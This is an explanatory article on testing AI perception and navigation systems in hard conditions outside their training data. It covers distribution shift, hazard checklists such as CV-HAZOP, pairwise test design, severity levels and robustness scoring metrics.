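# Testing AI perception and navigation systems in deliberately hard conditions outside their training data

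## What these tests measure

A perception system is software that turns camera, lidar or radar data into a description of the surroundings. (Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses.) A navigation system is software that works out where a vehicle or robot is and steers it to a goal. Driverless cars, delivery drones and walking robots need both. Developers usually score these systems on data similar to their training data. Other tests measure how far performance falls in conditions chosen because they should be hard, such as fog, darkness, a failed camera or an unfamiliar city.

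Models built for one platform, viewpoint, kind of weather or sensor layout often perform far worse when that changes, according to *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a report on a competition that drew 143 teams.

### From the lens to the brakes

A perception system's output depends on its job. An object detector draws a 2D or 3D box around each car, cyclist and pedestrian, and gives it a class and a confidence score. A segmentation model assigns every pixel a class, such as road, kerb, sky or person. A navigation system outputs a position, then a path or a steering command. The competition that Kong and colleagues ran covers much of this range. One track tested whether detectors could draw reliable 3D boxes using sensors on cars, drones and four-legged robots, and another tested whether a system could find a route through a crowd that the people in it would find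 acceptable.

Automatic emergency braking is a good example for following a single camera image through a system, because the task is simple and US regulation defines it. The federal rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, describes a system that detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes by itself. It binds most new light vehicles from September 2029. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of any autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act.

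Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian. Light passes through the windscreen and the camera lens to a chip, which turns it into a grid of numbers. A neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings come from training on examples, takes in the grid and outputs boxes around the objects it detects. One box should enclose the pedestrian, with a confidence of, say, 0.9. The software discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, estimates the distance to whatever remains, and links boxes across successive frames to get a closing speed. The decision to brake is then mostly arithmetic, as the software divides distance by closing speed to get the time to collision and applies the brakes when that time drops below a limit.

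Fog affects perception near the start of this chain. It scatters light, which reduces the contrast between the pedestrian's outline and the road. If the confidence comes out at 0.4, the box falls below the threshold, and every later stage processes the scene as if the pedestrian weren't there, even if those stages work correctly. A milder failure is a box that appears late. At 50 km/h a car covers nearly 14 metres a second, so in half a second of delay it travels about 7 metres. A tester can measure the loss in the boxes or in how the car drives, and the two results may differ because one missed box matters little if the next frame has it.

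### What an ordinary test score covers

The training distribution is the range of situations the training examples come from, together with how often each occurs, such as the share of motorway or city driving, or of noon or dusk. To check the finished network, the developer keeps part of the same recordings out of training and scores the network on that part. This held-out test is good at catching a network that has merely memorised its examples. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, observe that researchers judge most image classifiers this way. The test relies on what Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that training data, test data and the data the system meets in use all come from one distribution.

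Suppose a detector is tested on 10,000 frames recorded during a dry summer in Arizona and gets 97% of them right. None of the frames contains fog, so the score would be the same whether the detector worked superbly in fog or failed completely. Even if 100 of the 10,000 frames were foggy, failing on all of them would lower the score by at most one percentage point.

A good score in easier conditions also gives little reason to expect a good score in hard ones. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) says it is reasonable to expect good results on inputs close to the training examples, but a network may well go wrong on inputs far from any of them.

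Tests of whole cars can have the same gap. In the federal braking standard, the run towards a stopped car begins five seconds of travel away from it, which is 111 metres at 80 km/h. The track is dry and the sensors are clean. The standard includes tests in darkness, but none while driving into a low sun, in rain, or when fog or smoke affects visibility. A car that is useless in fog could therefore still pass.

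### Three ways the data can shift

Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source or set of conditions than the system's training data. Statisticians classify these shifts by what has changed.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking each input to its correct answer does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The images are darker and noisier, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. The causes they list are a camera that has started to blur, a loose sensor mount, more rain or fog than the designers planned for, and a car built for US roads but shipped to Britain.

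In a label shift, each kind of thing looks the same as in the training data, but some kinds appear more often. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) creates this shift for a steering model by removing frames where the correct steering angle is near zero and adding sharp left and right turns. A model that has learned to steer nearly straight when uncertain will do worse, because that is now correct less often.

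In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. A car at a red light at an empty junction is allowed to turn right in most of the United States but not in New York City, even though the camera image can be identical. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no learning system can be robust to arbitrary changes of this sort, because they lie outside anything the system could have learned from.

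A hard test suite is a fixed set of test cases chosen because they are expected to lower performance. Most hard suites produce covariate shift because of how they are built. Hendrycks and Dietterich take labeled photographs, add noise, blur, snow or fog by algorithm, and keep the labels. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses the same method for covariate shift, but for concept shift it keeps the images and swaps the labels. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, classes changes in weather and lighting, and sensor failure, as covariate shift because the content of the scene stays the same. Recordings from real roads can mix more than one kind of shift. A drive in heavy snow probably contains fewer cyclists than a drive in June, which adds label shift to the change in the images.

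We can tell whether the right answer for an input has changed only if that input, or a similar one, appears in both datasets being compared. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when the two sets of inputs do not cover the same range. In a corruption test, the designer assumes that the clean photograph's label still applies to the corrupted version. That is reasonable for light fog. If the fog is so thick that the pedestrian is no longer visible, the label "pedestrian" is still true of the street, but the image contains no evidence of one.

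### Hard and unfamiliar are different things

Some test conditions are both outside the training data and difficult, but others are only one or the other, and treating the two properties as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

Some inputs are familiar but still hard. A distant pedestrian, half hidden by a parked van at dusk, is hard for a detector that has trained on thousands of such scenes. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), one network even misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

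Other inputs are unfamiliar but easy. A bus in a colour that appears nowhere in the training set is new, but most detectors will find it. Guérin and colleagues brightened ordinary test photographs step by step, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The images were already unlike the training data after the first step, when the network still got four out of five right. Guérin and colleagues conclude that nobody can say at which step the images became out-of-distribution without choosing a threshold.

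Some inputs are both unfamiliar and inherently difficult, such as dense fog for a network that has never trained on fog. Hard test suites mostly target these inputs. A tester can't tell from a falling score which property caused it, and the remedies differ. If the system fails because fog is new to it, more foggy training data should help. If it fails because the fog has completely hidden a pedestrian from the camera, no amount of training will help, and the car needs another sensor or a lower speed.

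One way to separate the two is to ask people. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, had 19 volunteers classify heavily distorted photographs in a laboratory and compared them with 58 vision models. Where people can still name the object, the information must be there, and a model that fails has only itself to blame. (On these images the best models matched or beat the best volunteers.)

Li and colleagues also point out that, for any hard test suite, whether an input is unfamiliar depends on what the network was trained on. Blurred and noisy pictures were new to networks trained on curated, clean photographs, but they are not new to a network trained on hundreds of millions of web images, where blur and noise are common. A suite can therefore stop being out-of-distribution even if its images never change. This is a problem when testing commercial driving systems, because outsiders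 can seldom inspect the training data, and a tester who knows that fog is hard for a system may not know whether the system was trained on it.

The developer's stated scope doesn't settle the question either. Hodge and colleagues describe a sign detector for the European market. Chinese traffic signs are outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer says the system is meant to work. But the detector may never have learned a rare European sign that is inside that domain, because only a handful of training images contained it.

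### Coping with a shift and noticing it

A system can respond well to an unfamiliar input in two separate ways. It can give the right answer anyway, or it can detect that the input is outside what it can handle and refuse, slow down or call for help. The second ability is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on aircraft landing by camera, defines the task as detecting and rejecting inputs from outside the training distribution.

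The braking standard treats noticing an obstructed sensor separately from braking well with one. It requires the system to monitor continuously for loss of performance caused by an obstructed sensor, and to light a warning for the driver. But its braking tests all use clean sensors, so the standard doesn't test how well a car brakes with mud on the camera.

Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a network's mistakes a perfect detector of shifted images would catch. Using 27 shifted image sets and two network designs, they simulated a detector that accepted every ordinary image and rejected every shifted one. In the most favourable case, in which the shifted images showed objects the network had no label for, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the mistakes. It did worse on altered images, such as blurred or brightened ones. The mistakes it missed were on ordinary images, all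 of which it accepted. It also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

The same mechanism applies to cars, but the percentages don't transfer, because these were small pictures of animals, vehicles and house numbers. If anything, the gap could be wider on a road, since most of what a car sees is ordinary and a larger share of its mistakes may therefore happen in ordinary scenes.

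A network's confidence is a poor substitute for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of recognition in open-ended settings, stresses that unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the system. An object detector can assign 0.95 confidence to a box that encloses nothing. So a fog test that reports only how many pedestrians a system found does not show whether the system could tell that it was missing some.

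### Who picks the condition, and what the tester controls

A chosen condition is one the test designer names in advance because it is likely to cause errors, such as fog with 50 metres of visibility. An adversarial condition is one someone finds by searching or optimising against the system until it fails, such as a sticker pattern tuned to hide a stop sign from one detector. An unmodelled condition is one neither the developer nor the test designer had listed.

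A hard test suite covers only the conditions its designers chose, so it is only as good as their list. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, explains why no such list is complete. To start, an engine needs fuel, a charged battery, and a tailpipe with no potato in it, and nobody can write down every condition of that last kind.

Tests in deliberately hard conditions trade control against realism. Researchers who add synthetic fog to existing images can compare the same image with and without fog, so nothing else differs, but synthetic fog may not behave like real fog. Recordings made in real fog get the optics right, but the traffic differs from that in the clear recordings and may account for part of any drop in performance. In a simulator, the tester can rerun the same street in sun and in fog, and the car's braking changes what it senses next, but the images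 and the physics are both modelled. On a test track, the car, sensors and brakes are real, and the tester still sets the speed and the target, for as many runs as time and money allow. Failures of deployed vehicles happen without experimental controls, and there is usually no count of similar journeys that ended safely, but these failures tend to reveal conditions that nobody had listed.

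## How hard conditions are chosen

A test designer cannot try every possible image. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) calculate in *CV-HAZOP* that the number of possible 640 by 480 pixel greyscale images with 256 brightness levels has more than 739,000 digits. Most of these images are noise, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. The designer therefore has to group images that are hard for the same reason, such as glare or a wall with no texture, and include examples from each group in the test suite.

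Finding the groups of conditions is difficult. People brainstorming will quickly think of fog, rain and darkness, but they are less likely to think of a street lamp that flickers out of step with the camera's shutter.

### A method from the chemical industry

Zendel and colleagues borrowed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a procedure chemical engineers use to work out what could go wrong in a plant. The engineers divide the plant into parts and list the quantities that describe each one, such as the flow through a pipe. They then combine each quantity with a fixed set of guide words, giving "no flow", "more flow", "less flow" and "reverse flow", and ask what each combination would mean and what would follow from it. The crudeness of the guide words is useful because engineers have to consider even combinations they would never have thought of, such as liquid running backwards through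 a pump.

Safety engineers also use other methods, such as fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to its possible causes. Zendel and colleagues preferred HAZOP because it works when analysts know little about the system at the start, and because its guide words prompt ideas.

To apply it to vision, they described seeing as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and enters a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. Information can be lost at every step, and a hazard is anything that causes a loss. They classified each hazard by where the loss first happens, so mud on a lens counted as a camera hazard even though its effect shows up in the algorithm's output.

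This gives seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Together they have 52 parameters. The medium, for example, has five: its transparency, colour spectrum, texture, effect on light waves (such as polarisation) and the particles in it. Seven of the 17 guide words come from ordinary HAZOP ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than"). The other ten, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower", cover space and time.

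Multiplying 52 by 17 gives 884 combinations. At least three people worked through each location, then compared and argued over their answers. Some combinations were meaningless; for example, a camera's electronics can't sensibly be "remote". Others had several meanings, which is why the finished list has 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report in the research magazine *ERCIM News* that the work took nine computer vision experts one year.

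### One row, from guide word to photograph

The *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, for example, applies guide words to the transparency of the medium. With "no", the air is opaque and the camera detects nothing inside it. The checklist also includes "more", meaning air that is clearer than expected, because extra contrast can cause errors and extra light can overexpose the image.

"Less" leads to row 183, where the meaning is "Medium is optically thicker than expected". As a result, less light gets through, and the risk is that low contrast causes mismatches.

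The word "mismatches" comes from stereo vision, which uses two cameras side by side. Each point in the scene appears at a slightly different place in the two images, and software matches the points and calculates distance from the shift. When contrast is low, many patches look alike, so the software may pair the wrong ones and get the distance wrong.

Row 183 is still too general to be a test case, because it could also describe smoke or murky water. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, report that analysts interpret such entries in considerably different ways. So they rewrote the list for one task, stereo vision in rooms and on roads. They set aside most entries about time, which left about 750, then removed those that didn't apply and merged duplicates until 117 remained. Row 183 now specifies an image in which fog or haze reduces visibility depending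 on distance from the camera, so a uniformly grey image doesn't qualify.

An annotator then looks for a photograph that fits. The affected area must be big enough to matter (Zendel and colleagues suggest 1/64 of the image), and the true distances there must be known. A photograph with only this hazard is better than one with several, because a failure then has one likely explanation. If no photograph fits, the designer can use the row as a description of what to record.

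### What KITTI and Middlebury left out

The 2015 study used the full list to audit three well-known stereo datasets. Two were editions of Middlebury, which shows indoor scenes, and the third was KITTI, which shows streets from a moving car. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to stereo vision and 552 irrelevant, and could not classify the other 106 from the images alone.

KITTI contained examples of 76 of the 289 relevant hazards (about 26%), the 2014 edition of Middlebury contained 57, and the 2006 edition contained 34. Dataset size explains only part of the difference. The 2014 Middlebury edition had fewer image pairs than the 2006 edition (23 against 26), but its makers had included more challenging scenes. Most of the hazards found involved too much light, too little light, blank surfaces, or objects hiding one another. Many effects of the medium, the sensor, and several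 lights at once appeared in none of the three datasets. These counts are generous, since a single image was enough to count a hazard as covered.

A list of hazards is useful only if algorithms do worse on them. To check this, annotators outlined the hazards in each image. Zendel and colleagues then ran six stereo algorithms on the datasets, counting a pixel as wrong if its shift was off by more than two pixels. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the error rate was higher inside the outlines than across the whole image. The increases ranged from 5% to more than 100%, with the middle of the range at about 60%. Boxes of the same size placed at random had error rates close to those of the whole image, so the small size of the outlined areas didn't explain the increase.

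The KITTI figures are not very reliable because the laser scanner that supplied the true distances returned usable values for only 46% of pixels overall and 37% of pixels inside the outlines. Reflections and very dark materials interfere with lasers too, so testers can easily end up without true measurements in the places they most want to score.

The people who drew the outlines were vision experts who already knew what makes stereo fail. The experiment shows that such experts can identify trouble spots when they use the checklist, but not that the guide words helped them find any they would otherwise have missed, because no group of experts did the same task without the list.

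The later study repeated the exercise with nine algorithms, including one built on a neural network, and again found hazard images concentrated among the difficult ones. In one comparison, 13 hazard frames from an animated film separated the algorithms about as well as 13 random frames did, and the tester also knew why each hazard frame was hard. This supports the hope Zendel and colleagues express in the *ERCIM News* article, to replace a million kilometres of test driving with 100 well-chosen ones, but 13 frames is slim evidence. Driving those 100 km could show what makes a system fail, but not how often it will fail, because that depends on how common each hazard is on real roads, and a checklist gives every entry equal weight.

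### Starting from where the vehicle will drive

A designer can also start from the vehicle's operational design domain. The standard ISO 34503 sorts the conditions in a domain into three groups. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as road types, junctions, bridges and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles such as fog and dust, and lighting. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle's own motion.

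The designer gives each attribute a few values, paying special attention to the edges of the domain. If the developer claims the car can drive in rain up to some intensity, the test suite should include rain of that intensity. This approach covers things that an analysis of the camera would miss, such as a roundabout or a herd of sheep. A sensible designer would also analyze the camera, because a developer's description of where the car may go is unlikely to mention problems such as ghost images from reflections between lenses.

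The trouble begins when conditions combine. Suppose a designer settles on five attributes with four values each:

- weather: clear, rain, fog, snow
- light: day, dusk, lit street at night, unlit road at night
- road: motorway, city street, country road, car park
- surface: dry, wet, icy, gravel
- obstacle: car, cyclist, pedestrian, animal

Five attributes with four values each make 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. If the tester runs each combination five times on a test track and each run takes an hour, the programme takes 5,120 hours. A sixth attribute with four values would quadruple that time.

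Pairwise coverage cuts this down by asking for less. Every value of every attribute must meet every value of every other attribute in at least one test, but larger combinations are left to chance. A smaller case with three attributes, each with two values, shows how it works. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Weather | Light | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | clean |
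| 2 | clear | night | dirty |
| 3 | fog | day | dirty |
| 4 | fog | night | clean |

Whichever two columns we pick, all four pairs of values are there.

For the larger example, the five attributes form ten pairs, and each pair of attributes has 16 pairs of values, so the suite must cover 160 pairs of values. One test covers ten of them, one for each pair of attributes. At least 16 tests are therefore necessary, and a known mathematical arrangement called an orthogonal array does it in exactly 16. The programme shrinks from 5,120 hours to 80. (Some combinations make no physical sense, and replacing them may cost a few extra tests.)

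Pairwise testing assumes that most failures are triggered by one condition or by two together. That assumption is risky for perception systems. None of the four tests in the table combines fog, night and a dirty lens. Suppose a detector identifies a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9 in good conditions, each of those three hazards lowers the confidence by 0.15, and the software discards any detection below 0.5. With any two hazards, the confidence is 0.6 and the car brakes, so every pairwise test would pass. With all three, the confidence is 0.45 and the software discards the detection.

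Covering all triples as well would take 64 tests in the larger example, still only a sixteenth of the full set. This seems worthwhile for conditions that weaken the same signal. Pairs are probably enough for largely unrelated conditions.

### How strong to make each condition

"Fog" on a list of conditions could mean anything from a light haze to fog too thick to see through, so designers use severity levels, which are numbered steps in the strength of a condition. Zendel and colleagues recommend test data of gradually increasing difficulty. Unlike a single foggy image, such data would show the point at which an algorithm fails.

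Physical units make the most useful steps. Meteorologists define visibility, roughly, as the distance at which 5% of the original contrast is left. If visibility is V, the share of contrast left at distance d is 0.05 raised to the power d/V. For a pedestrian 40 metres away:

- at 200 metres of visibility, 55% of the contrast is left
- at 100 metres, 30%
- at 50 metres, 9%

Each step halves visibility, but the last step removes a much larger fraction of the remaining contrast than the first. Labeling the levels only 1, 2 and 3 would hide this difference.

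Severity levels also can't be compared across conditions. LAION-C, a suite of distorted photographs by Li and colleagues, has six distortions, each with five levels that rank difficulty only within that distortion. At level 3, a large vision network identified 95% of images in which alternate squares had been brightened and darkened, but only 36% of images rebuilt from tiles of other photographs.

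Li and colleagues set the levels from almost trivial to almost impossible. At the hardest level, either people or a standard network did no better than guessing, which is about 6% correct with 16 categories. This leaves future models room to improve, but it raises the question of how hard a test can get before it stops measuring anything.

A hard condition has to be solvable in principle, at least for part of the severity scale. In the earlier fog example, with 50 metres of visibility and a pedestrian 100 metres away, 0.25% of the contrast is left. Even a white coat against a black wall would differ from the wall by less than one of 256 evenly spaced brightness levels. Every detector working from that image will fail, so the results can't be used to compare detectors.

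Li and colleagues checked this by taking a network never trained on their distortions and training it further on more than 336,000 distorted images. If the distortions had destroyed the information, the extra training would not have helped. The table gives the percentage of images identified correctly, averaged over the five levels, and the best human volunteer's score on each distortion.

| Distortion | Network before | Network after | Best volunteer |
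|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other photographs | 45.2 | 80.6 | 58.0 |
| Vertical line segments | 51.2 | 93.6 | 55.3 |
| Digital glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.7 |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 63.4 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 40.4 |
| Overlaid stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 35.7 |

Most of the information was still there, although the strongest mosaics and stickers may have been too difficult even after training. The volunteers' scores are a warning about using people as the only check, because a machine may solve a case that people can't. The best volunteer got 40% of the images with overlaid shapes right, and the retrained network got 90%. (The volunteers had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and two more to answer, so they weren't at their most careful.)

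But the network may not have recognized the object itself. At the strongest level, stickers covered about 92% of it, and Li and colleagues think the models were using bits of background. That is good enough for labelling a photograph, but a car that infers a pedestrian from a zebra crossing will miss one who crosses elsewhere.

A second sensor offers a different check. If radar detects a pedestrian the camera missed, the pedestrian was detectable, but the image lacked the information needed to find them. The miss is then not a failure of the camera software, though it is still a failure of the car as a whole if the car carries radar.

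Test cases that no system can solve are still useful if the designer changes what counts as a correct answer. Zendel and colleagues separate border cases, which should still produce meaningful output, from negative cases, where they expect the system to fail but want it to do so in a defined way, such as by marking part of the image as invalid. Their list includes different patterns of dirt on the two cameras as a border case and a cloud of pollen that obscures the whole scene as a negative case. The boundary depends on the operational design domain, so heavy snow is a border case for a car whose developer says it can drive in snow but a negative case for a car that isn't meant to.

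### Conditions the model has already seen

A condition can be well chosen and solvable but still familiar to the network, as blur is to a network trained on web images. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a public collection of web images, and easily found pictures with noise, blur and weather similar to those in ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's older suite of corrupted photographs.

LAION-C uses invented distortions, such as mosaics and stickers, that are too strange to be common online. The paper gives two further pieces of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained networks than ImageNet-C. The networks performed worse on it, and it also differed more from the LAION images. On a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, LAION-C scored about 70 against LAION, while ImageNet-C scored about 40.

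The difficulty argument is weak by itself. A picture that is 90% hidden by stickers would be hard even for a network trained on thousands of them, so a low score doesn't show that the images are new. The distance measure is better evidence, although it relies on features from a network that learned from image-caption pairs.

The suite separates models that score about the same on older tests. The network in the table above scored 99.8% on clean images in the same 16 categories and about 57% on the distorted ones. The best network in the published results averaged 67.5%. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 54.1% and 50.2%. The best volunteers averaged 55.2%, and volunteers as a whole 47.0%. The finding that machines beat people therefore holds by a good margin for the strongest specialised networks, but not for every capable model of the time.

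*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) instead kept the existing test images and removed the overlap from the training data. It studied how CLIP, a network that learns by matching pictures to captions, handles a change of style from photographs to drawings, paintings and other renditions. CLIP does remarkably well on renditions, and the paper tests whether it had learned to generalise or had simply trained on a lot of drawings.

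Earlier researchers had deleted training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But deleting near-copies of a test sketch leaves millions of other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition (such as a sketch) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on 13,000 of those labels. They then applied the classifiers to about 200 million images, with a threshold at which 98% of the images accepted as natural were natural. This left 57 million photographs. At least 16 million of the original images, nearly 8%, were renditions.

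One CLIP model was trained from scratch on the photographs, and another on 57 million images drawn at random from the unfiltered collection. On photographs the two scored similarly, at 39.7% and 37.0% correct. On renditions the model trained on photographs scored 17.8%, and the other scored 39.6%. The gap stayed much the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Retraining the first model with 16 million of its photographs replaced by renditions raised its rendition score to 42.1%.

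This is stronger evidence than a new test suite can provide, because only the training data changed. More than half of CLIP's apparent skill with unfamiliar styles came from examples of those styles in its training data.

The method is hard to copy for driving because it requires access to the training data and the budget to retrain a large network, which in practice means the developer has to do it. Weather is also harder to sort than style. A drawing is usually recognisable as a drawing, but haze thickens gradually into fog, so a filter would need a cutoff between them. Inventing new distortions costs less and outsiders can do it, but a photograph rebuilt from tiles of other photographs, for example, doesn't resemble anything a car will encounter.

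How much overlap between training data and test conditions matters depends on what the tester wants to find out. If the question is whether a car can drive in fog, the overlap is not a problem, and the car should have trained on fog. The overlap matters when a tester uses fog as a stand-in for conditions nobody has thought of, on the reasoning that a system that copes with one unfamiliar condition will probably cope with another. A good score in fog supports that reasoning only if the system had not trained on fog.

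### What the list leaves out

No list of hard conditions is complete, as Dietterich's example of the potato in the tailpipe shows. Guide words help because they make people consider combinations they would have skipped, but people still choose the parameters and decide what each combination means. Because the 2015 checklist describes a camera receiving light, it has no locations for radar echoes, an outdated map or a driver who waves the car through a red light, and combining guide words will not produce them.

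Zendel and colleagues call the list unfinished and say it should grow with lessons from evaluations and from systems already in operation. They made it public so that others could add to it, and the same group later used the idea of visual hazards to assemble WildDash, a collection of real driving scenes. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, likewise treats finding unknown hazardous situations as ongoing work.

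Suppose a delivery robot stops in a shopping centre because it mistakes a ceiling lamp's reflection in a wet floor for an obstacle. An investigator can find where the information first went wrong and look for the matching row in the checklist. The checklist already has entries for reflections, so the likely fault is that nobody turned the row into a test, and the remedy is to record some wet floors for one. If there had been no such row, the investigator would add it, and might then apply the other guide words to the same parameter to find other missing entries.

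Adding the causes of past failures to a list of test conditions improves the list, provided someone investigates each failure and publishes the findings, but it doesn't help the first robot that fails from a given cause.

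## How performance is scored

A hard test suite produces thousands of right and wrong answers, which testers summarize in one or two numbers. Several formulas are in common use, and they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

Suppose two image classifiers, A and B, label the same pictures, first clean and then corrupted. An older reference model does the same. Their error rates are:

| System | Clean | Corrupted |
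|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 80% |
| A | 30% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 50% |

B makes fewer mistakes than A in both columns. But corruption adds 40 points to B's error rate and only 30 to A's, so one could reasonably call A more robust.

### Errors compared with a reference model

Getting half the pictures wrong is a decent result in thick fog and a terrible one in slightly brighter light. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a system's errors by those of a reference model, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each type of corruption, they add up the error rates over five severity levels:

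corruption error = 100 × (system's summed errors) ÷ (reference model's summed errors)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average score across all corruption types, of which ImageNet-C has 15. Lower is better, and 100% means as many errors as the reference model. In the example, A scores 75% (60 ÷ 80) and B scores 62.5% (50 ÷ 80). B ranks higher, which is the right result if the goal is simply to make the fewest mistakes in bad conditions.

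B's advantage may come only from being a better classifier in general, though. To measure the decline by itself, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error at each severity level, for both the system and the reference model:

relative corruption error = 100 × (rise in system's error) ÷ (rise in reference model's error)

Now A scores 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and B scores 40 ÷ 40, or 100%. A does better, and B degrades exactly as much as the old reference model. The relative mCE is the average of this score over corruption types. Its weakness is that a consistently bad system can do well on it. A classifier that gets 80% of pictures wrong in any weather has a relative corruption error of zero, which looks perfect.

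Dividing by a reference model also has a side effect. Where the reference model makes few errors, each of the tested system's errors counts for more. Suppose the corrupted pictures are one third dark, one third rainy and one third foggy, with these error rates:

| System | Dark | Rain | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 45% | 30% | 50% |

If the reference model errs on 80% of each kind, the mCEs are still 75 for A and 62.5 for B. A reference model that errs on 40% of the dark pictures and on all of the others also averages 80%, but with it A's mCE is (125 + 60 + 70) ÷ 3, or 85, and B's is (187.5 + 45 + 30) ÷ 3, or 87.5, which puts A ahead although neither A nor B has changed.

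The reference figures vary in practice, and two published mCEs are comparable only if they were divided by the same ones. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, note that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, and they state whose AlexNet figures they used. They also report the plain average error, which needs no reference model.

### How much of the clean score survives

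Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, introduced RoboBEV, a test suite for software that combines images from several cameras on a car into a view from above. They score detectors from 0 to 1 with the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines how well a system finds objects with how accurately it judges their position, size, direction and speed. For each type of corruption, they average this score over three severity levels and compare it with the clean score:

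resilience rate = 100 × (average score under corruption) ÷ (score on clean data)

When accuracy is the score, A keeps 40 of its 70 points (57%) and B keeps 50 of its 90 (56%), so they nearly tie. This percentage can help an engineer who knows a system's clean score estimate how much lower it will be in bad weather.

The same data look quite different in terms of mistakes. Corruption doubles A's error rate and multiplies B's by five.

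A high resilience rate is easier to get when a system's clean score is low. A system that ignores its camera and guesses keeps 100% of its accuracy. In RoboBEV, the model with the highest average resilience rate, 77%, had a clean score of only 0.26, compared with 0.42 for the reference detector. The rate also doesn't show how well a system performs in hard conditions. Two other detectors in the suite, DETR3D and Sparse4D, tied on mCE and both fell to about 0.30, but DETR3D kept 71% of its clean score and Sparse4D kept 55%, because Sparse4D had started higher.

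### Accuracy on the line

Better classifiers usually do better on hard pictures too, so part of any good score in hard conditions is ordinary skill. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate that part out. They took 78 networks with no special robustness training and plotted each network's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the ordinary one. The points fell close to a line, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a network of a given ordinary accuracy. Then:

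effective robustness = (accuracy on shifted data) − (accuracy the line predicts)

To apply this to A and B, we have to invent a line. Suppose corruption divides an ordinary model's odds of a right answer by six. The reference model gets 60% of clean pictures right, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing by six gives 0.25, or 20% right, so the reference model is exactly on the line. For A the line predicts 28%, and A gets 40%, so its effective robustness is +12 points. For B the line predicts 60%, and B gets 50%, so its effective robustness is −10 points. B is still more accurate than A in fog and darkness, but less accurate than we would expect from its score on clean pictures.

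These results depend heavily on the slope of the line. A line through the same reference model but half as steep (in log-odds) predicts 24% for A and 38% for B. B's effective robustness then changes from −10 to +12, and A's becomes +16. A single reference model can't determine the slope, which is why Taori and colleagues needed dozens.

Researchers can use effective robustness to test whether a new training method does more than make the network better in general. A method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when they apply the method to a given network. A useful method needs to be positive on both measures. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial inputs averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but versions of one common design trained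 this way lost 8.5 points of accuracy on average.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how widely such lines occur. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested them on several kinds of shift. Before fitting the lines, they stretched both axes with the probit function, which makes the step from 98% to 99% larger than the step from 50% to 51%. A straight line accounted for 99% of the variation between models for synthetic fog added to small photographs, and 98% for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world. Training a model longer or on more of the same data moved it along the same line.

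Miller and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each of two classes is a round cloud of points. The shift moves the clouds closer together by a factor α, widens them by a factor γ, and pushes their centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random push almost certainly misses the direction the classifier relies on, so it does little harm. Plotting accuracy after the shift against ordinary accuracy on the stretched axes then gives a straight line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy drops to about 82%, and one with 70% drops to about 64%. The argument fails if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the direction.

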